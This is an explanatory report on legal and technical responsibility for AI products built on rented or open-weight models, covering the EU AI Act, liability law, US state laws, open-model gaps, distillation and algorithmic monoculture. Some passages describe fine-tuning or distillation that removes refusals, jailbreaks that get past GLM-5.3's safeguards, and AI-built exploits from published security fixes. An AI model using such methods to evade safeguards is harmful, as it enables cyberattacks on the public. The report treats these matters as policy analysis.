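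The rules on recruitment apply mainly to the Dublin company. The Act lists recruitment among its "high-risk" uses, so the company must manage the tool's risks, document how it works, keep logs and ensure that a person can oversee it. It must also declare how accurate the tool is, check that the tool meets the requirements before selling it, and watch for problems afterwards. A small firm can use a simplified form for the documentation, but it must provide the same protection as a large one. The supermarket chain must follow the company's instructions, assign somebody competent to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

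None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were late.

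Systems already on sale get a further concession. If the Dublin company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This concession is hard to rely on with a rented model, because foundries retire old models and the company would then have to switch to another. The regulation does not specify whether switching models counts as a significant change, though a new model could easily alter how the tool ranks people.

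### When does an integrator become a model provider?

An integrator that retrains a model heavily enough takes on some of the foundry's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an integrator becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the integrator can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

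Suppose the foundry used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. The Dublin company fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old applications, or about 100 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The company could do about 170,000 times as much training before it reached the threshold.

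Almost no integrator will cross such a line, as the Commission intends. An integrator that did would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The test is weak because computing power is a poor measure of what a modification does. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that it typically costs less than 1% of the original training. An integrator could therefore remove most of a model's refusals and remain far below the threshold. It would still be the provider of its own product, but if that product were not on the high-risk list, it would have few obligations under the Act.

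### What the foundry owes the integrator

Article 25 of the Act connects the duties of the two companies. It covers two situations, and the Omnibus strengthened the rules for both.

The first is the Dublin company's. It builds a high-risk product with another firm's model, so the two firms must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces this wording, which now explicitly lists suppliers of AI models. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported that officials in the European Parliament wanted to extend the duties to foundries and make breaches punishable. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes both changes. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is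 higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm.

In the second situation, someone turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one. If the supermarket chain cancels its contract with the Dublin company and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chain then takes on every duty the Dublin company would have had. The chatbot's maker must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

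The maker can avoid this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. The supermarket chain would then have to meet all the duties with no right to help.

A disclaimer in the small print may not be enough to rule out high-risk uses. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer fails if the provider's other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable, for example if its website advertises help with shortlisting job candidates. The draft covers classification, so it doesn't directly define "clearly specified", but a regulator would probably look at the same evidence. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are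 High-Risk* (2026) expects the final version before December 2027, and notes that it won't be binding.

A foundry that excludes high-risk uses also loses business. Anthropic's usage policy allows customers to rank job candidates if a qualified person reviews the result, so Anthropic could hardly claim to have ruled out recruitment. The law's exception for such exclusions appears only in the paragraph about converted products, not in the one about written agreements, so a foundry that knowingly rents a model to a recruitment company would find it difficult to refuse to help.

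That paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maker of an open-weight model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on it, including companies it has never heard of. Nobody has explained how that would work. The summary of MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists responsibilities along the supply chain among the subjects of the Commission's planned guidance.

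Article 25 starts to apply on the same dates as the other high-risk rules. Until December 2027, the Dublin company can demand the standard documents that foundries must already give all integrators, but it has no right under the Act to a list of failure modes or to access for testing.

### Two sets of regulators

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended Act, it also supervises most products that a foundry builds on its own model, with exceptions such as products that have their own safety laws. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, whereas the Irish authorities supervise the Dublin company.

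So a foundry deals with one specialist regulator, while integrators are spread across 27 countries. An Irish inspector who suspected that the bias came from the rented model could ask the AI Office to obtain the foundry's technical documentation. This is slower than having one authority for both companies, and it works only if the inspector recognises that the fault may lie in the model.

### Who pays when a product causes harm?

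Fines under the AI Act go to the state, and victims have to seek compensation under other laws. One of these is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the victim can't show that anyone was careless.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. It also covers components. If a defective model makes a finished product defective, and the product's maker agreed to include the model, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. The two companies can't remove that right by contract.

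The directive would do little for the rejected mothers, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses such as missing the chance of a job. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. The mothers' main claim would be against the supermarket chain, under discrimination law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

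The directive matters more for products that can injure people, such as the tool that answers tenants' messages about gas leaks. A tenant hurt in an explosion could sue both the tool's maker and the foundry. The foundry would not be liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product, such as a standing instruction to keep every reply short and calm. To find out where the defect came from, the tenant can ask the court to make the companies disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

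### American laws on large developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act has the same revenue threshold, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which no other state law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

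If the Dublin company sold its tool in these states, it would have no duties under the three laws. The laws also deal with a different kind of harm. California's, for instance, concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage.

Other American laws deal with biased hiring, and they mostly put the legal duty on the employer. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate. Employers will often need help from the company that built the tool to comply with these laws.

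| Law | When it applies | Model foundry | Dublin company | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Document the model, inform integrators, manage systemic risks | Nothing, unless it retrains the model on a huge scale | Nothing |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 | Agree in writing to help the company | Manage risks, document, test and monitor the tool | Oversee the tool and tell applicants |
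| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Pay for injuries from a defective model | Pay for injuries from a defective tool | Nothing, as a user |
| SB 53 (California) | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework and report incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a framework, report incidents and pay for audits | Nothing | Nothing |

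Congress has not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

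The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party, so a foundry could be drawn into a case about an integrator's product. It is less clear whether a biased ranking would count as unintended, since the tool would be doing its intended job badly.

### Two cases in American courts

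*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a real recruitment tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had handed its software their traditional job of screening candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, but they mean that a company in the Dublin firm's position can't assume that only its customers will be sued.

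That case did not extend to the foundry, but *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and she sued both the app's maker and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the claim was right.

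The judge was applying an established American rule. The maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in fitting it into the product and the combination causes the harm. A foundry that only rents out a sound model is fairly safe under this rule. A foundry that sends engineers to help build a customer's product takes on more legal risk, even though their help may make the product safer. Foundries' lawyers might reasonably advise them not to work on the products that most need their attention.

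### Should the law regulate firms that modify models?

Williams and colleagues compare two main ways to deal with integrators that make a model more dangerous. A government can regulate those integrators directly, or it can require the foundry to control what they do.

Direct regulation lets the authorities act against the firm that caused the problem without relying on the foundry to step in. It also gives well-meaning firms clear instructions. But there are many firms to oversee. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Inspecting them all would be expensive, and the paperwork would burden the smallest firms most. Many firms would also struggle to judge a risk in a model they can't examine.

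Regulating through the foundry involves far fewer companies. The law could require foundries to check who is modifying a model, limit what they can change, watch for broken safeguards, and leave a safety margin for improvements that customers might make. Many foundries already do some of this. But if the foundry misses something, the regulator may have no power over the integrator. A foundry might also ban modifications altogether to protect itself, or store customers' conversations longer than the customers would like. Most of these controls don't work once people have downloaded the model.

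Williams and colleagues recommend regulating the foundries first and giving everyone else voluntary guidance. They would add duties for a small group of integrators if harms from modified models built up. This group would consist of firms that had modified a regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the result might be unacceptably dangerous. These firms would have to register and show that the risk was under control.

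This test is based on what a modification does, so it is better targeted than the one-third rule. It would cover a firm that cheaply strips out a model's refusals. It is also easier to dispute, because a firm has to judge its own risk. There is little evidence yet on how urgent the matter is. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

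The proposal wouldn't help the rejected mothers, because the Dublin company fine-tuned its model without touching the safeguards and had no reason to expect a catastrophe. Biased hiring needs a law about hiring, which the AI Act's high-risk rules provide.

### Firms too small to pay

The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a company that couldn't pay the damages. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that might cause more harm than it could pay for has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance.

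Suppose the Dublin company has €1 million, and a badly biased ranking could cost applicants €20 million. Better testing would cost €60,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. That would save applicants an average of €100,000 a year, so the testing is worth doing. But the company can't lose more than its €1 million, so the testing would save it an average of only €5,000 a year, and it won't pay for the testing if money is all it cares about.

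In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell treated a firm's inability to pay for harm as a reason to set safety rules in advance, but argued that lawsuits work better when firms know more about their risks than the regulator does. Both points apply to small integrators, which know their products better than any official could but can't pay for a disaster. A sensible compromise is to require certain tests, or insurance, and let the firm decide the rest.

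The law could also make a richer company share liability. If the foundry had to pay when the Dublin company couldn't, it would want to see test results before renting out the model, or would charge risky customers more. The Product Liability Directive imposes this kind of liability for injuries that a defective model helps to cause, but it gives the foundry no reason to check an integrator whose own instructions cause the harm. A foundry liable for every customer's mistakes might stop serving small firms, because checking each firm would cost more than the firm pays.

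Laufer and colleagues showed that a weak safety standard applied only to integrators can lead the foundry to do less work on safety.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Foundries can reasonably object to broad liability because they can't predict everything their customers will do. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that some risks appear only once an integrator has combined a model with particular tools in a particular setting. Negligence law generally holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen.

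The objection is stronger for some failures than for others. A foundry whose usage policy has rules for ranking job applicants could foresee that customers would use its model for that. It could also test whether the model tends to mark people down for career breaks. But it could not know that hardly any of the supermarket chain's past recruits, whose applications the Dublin company used for fine-tuning, had taken one.

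In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) propose dividing responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The firm that uses the AI would keep the main responsibility, but regulators could also act against its suppliers. Microsoft funded the research and is a large supplier, so the conclusion does not favor the funder.

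To gather the evidence needed to apply the principle, an investigator could write pairs of applications that differ only in a five-year break and run them through the foundry's original model, the fine-tuned model and the finished tool. If the break lowers an applicant's ranking by two places with the original model, three after fine-tuning and 40 in the finished tool, most of the fault lies in the company's own instructions or software. The Dublin company can run this test now only if the foundry still offers the original model.

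### What a contract can shift

Companies often agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. One way is an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. Williams and colleagues point out that in an agreement between a foundry and an integrator, either could indemnify the other.

The best-known indemnities in AI concern copyright. In late 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the models' outputs. Such a promise wouldn't help the Dublin company with a discrimination claim. Software suppliers also commonly limit what they will pay a customer to the past year's fees. If the Dublin company pays €60,000 a year for its model and loses a €2 million case because of a fault in it, under such a limit it would have to pay the remaining €1.94 million itself.

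A small integrator usually has to accept the foundry's standard terms. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that American software suppliers have sometimes used their position to push risks onto users who couldn't control them. Article 25 lets the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms free of charge. These would at least show a small firm what it could ask for, but a foundry could decline to use them.

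Contracts decide which company bears the cost in the end, but they can't stop a victim from suing under the Product Liability Directive or a regulator from imposing a fine. The directive lets a small software supplier and a manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't try to recover its losses from the supplier. That rule suits a small firm that supplies a large one, but in AI the supplier is usually the much larger company.

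An indemnity also protects the foundry only up to the amount that the company giving it can pay. If the Dublin company promises to cover all of the foundry's losses and a court then awards €20 million against the foundry, the foundry can recover at most the €1 million that the company has.

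## Can integrators do without the model foundries?

Most integrators could replace a model foundry that refused to serve them, many within days, and some would save money. A refusal matters more to a customer who needs the newest capabilities, because open-weight models usually take several months to match them.

### Switching to another laboratory

If Anthropic cut off the company whose tool answers tenants' messages, the simplest replacement would be a model from OpenAI or Google. The company would open an account, change some code and repeat its tests.

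A customer that switches to a cheaper model might lose very little quality. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of economically useful work in its Intelligence Index. In August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on this index and cost $2.34 per task, while Grok 4.6 scored 61 and cost $0.84. Switching from Opus 5 to Grok 4.6 would have lowered the score by two points and the cost per task by almost two-thirds.

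Testing a new model usually takes longer than switching to it. The maker of the medical chatbot would need almost four weeks of a clinician's time to check 3,000 replies from the new model. An integrator that keeps a second model tested and ready can switch the same day.

So a laboratory that acts alone can't keep a determined customer off the market. The other laboratories would have to refuse the customer too, and they may not know why it left the first one.

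### Using an open-weight model

No laboratory can cut off an integrator that has its own copy of a model. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, and compared it with other models on coding tasks from Amazon's businesses. Ergo completed 65.4% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%, according to Amazon (2026). Ergo cost $1.41 per task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, which implies about $14 per task for Opus.

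Over 100 tasks, Ergo would save about $1,270 but fail about 20 more times. It therefore saves money overall only if the company can deal with each extra failure for less than about $64, which might pay for an hour of a programmer's time.

The loss of quality also varies with the work. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo scored 70.0 and Opus 5.5 scored 69.5 on a test of routine professional tasks, but Ergo scored only 21.3 to Opus's 61.2 on a test of scientific computing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will adopt open models mainly for repetitive automation. Savings are often smaller than Ergo's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, puts the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's.

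Running a large model privately is expensive. According to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, the smallest version of Ergo's weights takes up 626 gigabytes, which would almost fill the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips and leave little room for processing messages. Two servers with eight chips each would cost about $29,000 a month at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour. Amazon's cloud charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes. If the repair company handled 10,000 messages a month, with 2,500 tokens in and 500 out for each, it would pay Amazon $40 a month.

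Few small firms will therefore run such a model themselves. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that some businesses accept the higher cost to keep their data private. The rest can use a smaller model, which lowers quality further, or rent the open model from a cloud host.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by asking how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until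 a better open model comes out.

Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap on its general index over all of 2026. Barry uses a cybersecurity version of that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind Barry's estimate in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some of them rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

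Two government bodies ran their own tests on the earlier GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared general and cyber abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

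| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Ergo (the best American open model) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated attacks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
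| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The private tests are probably a better guide for integrators, because developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. Amazon found the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on a public coding test but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on tasks that Amazon had kept private.

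All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available. As Raschka points out, a laboratory may have reached the same level earlier with an unreleased model.

### Training a custom model

Cursor, whose coding tool competes with the laboratories' own, moved part of its business from rented models to one it had trained. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published those weights in late January, so the work took less than two months. Cursor priced Composer 2 at about a tenth of what Anthropic charged per token for Claude Opus 4.6. In Cursor's own tests, Composer 2 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 at command-line work and clearly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

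Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used for the original model. That is about nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold, so Cursor may be one of the very few integrators that count as model providers.

Composer 2 reduced Cursor's dependence on OpenAI before OpenAI decided to withdraw its models, and Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, has models of its own. OpenAI's withdrawal could take away a popular option from Cursor's users, but it could hardly shut the product down. Cursor still depended on Moonshot to publish a strong model, and it trained and ran Composer 2 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models.

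Most custom models need far less computing. The Dublin recruitment company's fine-tuning, at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, would take one H100 about 42 hours at 40% of its top speed. That would cost about $100 at the same assumed price. Preparing the data and testing the result would cost much more and probably take weeks. The company could also hire a training service.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can also be cheap. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected more than 13 million answers from Claude. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, these would have cost about $650,000, compared with the billions that leading laboratories spend. MiniMax still had to pay for training, and resellers may have charged a different price.

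A copier can't start until the stronger model is available, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. The copy may also be weak at anything the copier didn't ask about, and it may lack the original's safeguards, because the copier can discard every refusal before training. Distilling Claude without permission also breaks Anthropic's usage policy, so an integrator that does it could lose access to Claude.

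On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

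The disagreement matters for oversight because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the official is right, laboratories could widen the gap by keeping resellers off their services, but if distillation is a minor factor, better account checks would change little.

GLM-5.3 somewhat supports the view that several factors matter. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 by having the model practise in simulated workplaces, where automatic graders scored its attempts. This method doesn't require answers from another company's model, though Z.ai may still have used distillation at an earlier stage. Nobody has published an estimate of how good the Chinese models would be without copying.

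### What five months of restriction achieved

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model could find a software flaw and build a complete working attack on it without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

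On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days.

GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was five points behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so a full match may have taken longer than five months. Open models also improved suddenly. In July, US and British government testers found that the open model Kimi K3 could not complete the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models,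 with their safeguards off, completed it on an average of 20.

Anthropic couldn't have gained this time on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month as Mythos Preview, had a similar cybersecurity score. If OpenAI had sold it without safeguards, attackers would have waited a few weeks at most.

Finding 10,000 flaws also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. Defenders could gain more from the same head start by delivering fixes faster.

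It is unclear how much harm followed. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But its weights had been public for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. In its November warning about cheap open models, the National Cyber Security Centre did not name the ones attackers were using.

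A commentary in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. The Mythos case only partly supports this. Restricting access did not keep the capability scarce for long, but it gave defenders months to work on securing their systems.

### Controlling the release

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before publishing it because, as AISI points out, it can't monitor or withdraw copies afterwards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

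The remaining refusals were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI had a similar result with the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

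Z.ai's delay was still a useful precedent. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Two weeks of testing can reveal a danger, but testing protects the public only if the developer is willing to change the model or keep the weights private.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. Leaving out hacking knowledge would be harder, because hacking relies on programming skill that customers want.

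Governments could forbid some releases. Mozilla reports that in 2026 the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. An American ban could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but it couldn't have recalled existing copies of Chinese models.

### Hubs, hosts and integrators

Many people download weights from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers publish models. A hub can delete a model, add a warning or ask users to identify themselves. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on abusive forum posts, but copies remained available elsewhere. Deletion probably works best against obscure modified models, such as a version of Kimi with its refusals removed, because fewer people will have kept a copy.

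Cloud hosts have more leverage over ordinary integrators, since the repair company won't pay $29,000 a month to avoid a $40 bill. A host that runs the model can check who its customers are, scan their requests and cut them off, much as a laboratory can. It could also apply one usage policy to every open model it offers. But it may have promised not to look closely at what customers send. Amazon, for example, serves Ergo with zero data retention, according to TrustList.

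Hosts have much less power over criminals. An attacker can choose a host with few checks, or rent bare servers and install the model on them. The company that owns the servers would then see the customer's heavy computing use, but normally not the prompts. An attack that needs $1,000 of computing is also far below the threshold in the November 2026 US rule on remote computing.

Training services can check a custom model before they hand it over. They could refuse data that seems designed to remove safeguards, and test whether the finished model still declines dangerous requests. A customer that does its own fine-tuning avoids these checks.

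Legal duties on integrators apply whichever model they use. From December 2027, the Dublin company will have to test its recruitment tool and keep logs even if it builds the tool on Ergo. Open weights could make these duties easier to meet in one respect, because nobody else can change or retire the company's copy. An investigator could run the same model years later to find out where a bias came from.

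The difficulty is finding the integrators. A laboratory knows which customers use its API, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has built products on it. Buyers may not know which model a product uses either. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the product was built on Kimi K2.5, which became public after a user spotted the model's name in the software's traffic. If integrators had to disclose which model they started from, someone who found a dangerous fault in Kimi K2.5 could at least work out which products to check.

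## What are the dangers of relying on a few companies for safety?

When thousands of products depend on a few laboratories, one faulty model can cause the same problem in all of them. Laboratories can use their power over customers for commercial ends, and governments can use that power for political or military ends. The laboratories also make serious mistakes, including with models that no customer has used.

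### How a better system can lead to worse decisions

If every farmer plants the same variety of wheat, one disease can destroy the whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with the same vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both employers the same ranking. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate on its list.

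Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer. A faulty ranking puts the best candidate last and leaves the other two in order. Each employer's own evaluators produce a faulty ranking 20% of the time, independently of the other's, and the algorithm produces one 5% of the time. The best candidate goes unhired only if both employers' rankings are faulty.

| Rankings used | Chance that nobody hires the best candidate | Average value to each employer | Total |
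|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 4% | 7.30 each | 14.60 |
| One uses the algorithm | 1% | 7.825 with the algorithm, 7.075 without | 14.90 |
| Both use the algorithm | 5% | 7.25 each | 14.50 |

Each employer is better off using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But when both use it, both do worse than they did with their own evaluators. The algorithm makes far fewer mistakes than the evaluators, but neither employer still uses evaluators who could correct them. In this example, this happens if the algorithm's error rate is between 4% and about 7.7%. Below that range, the employers do better in total by sharing the algorithm. Above it, an employer whose competitor used the algorithm would keep its own evaluators.

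Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that evaluators of any accuracy can fall into this trap under two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second. The employer that hires second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The example meets both conditions.

The loss in the example is under 1%, and there is some theoretical reason to expect modest losses elsewhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on losses in a related kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

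But an average can hide severe harm to individuals. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million. If they all use the same tool with a 5% error rate, the chance is one in 20. Mothers returning to work could be rejected by many employers at once in this way if those employers all bought the Dublin company's recruitment tool.

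### Do different models make different mistakes?

An integrator might try to avoid shared errors by asking models from several laboratories and taking the majority answer. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer, using hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. That pair was extreme, but agreement was substantial in general. It was also higher between more accurate models,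 so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

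A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four models in the study got the same six wrong. The two companies' models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, but one of the comparisons used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

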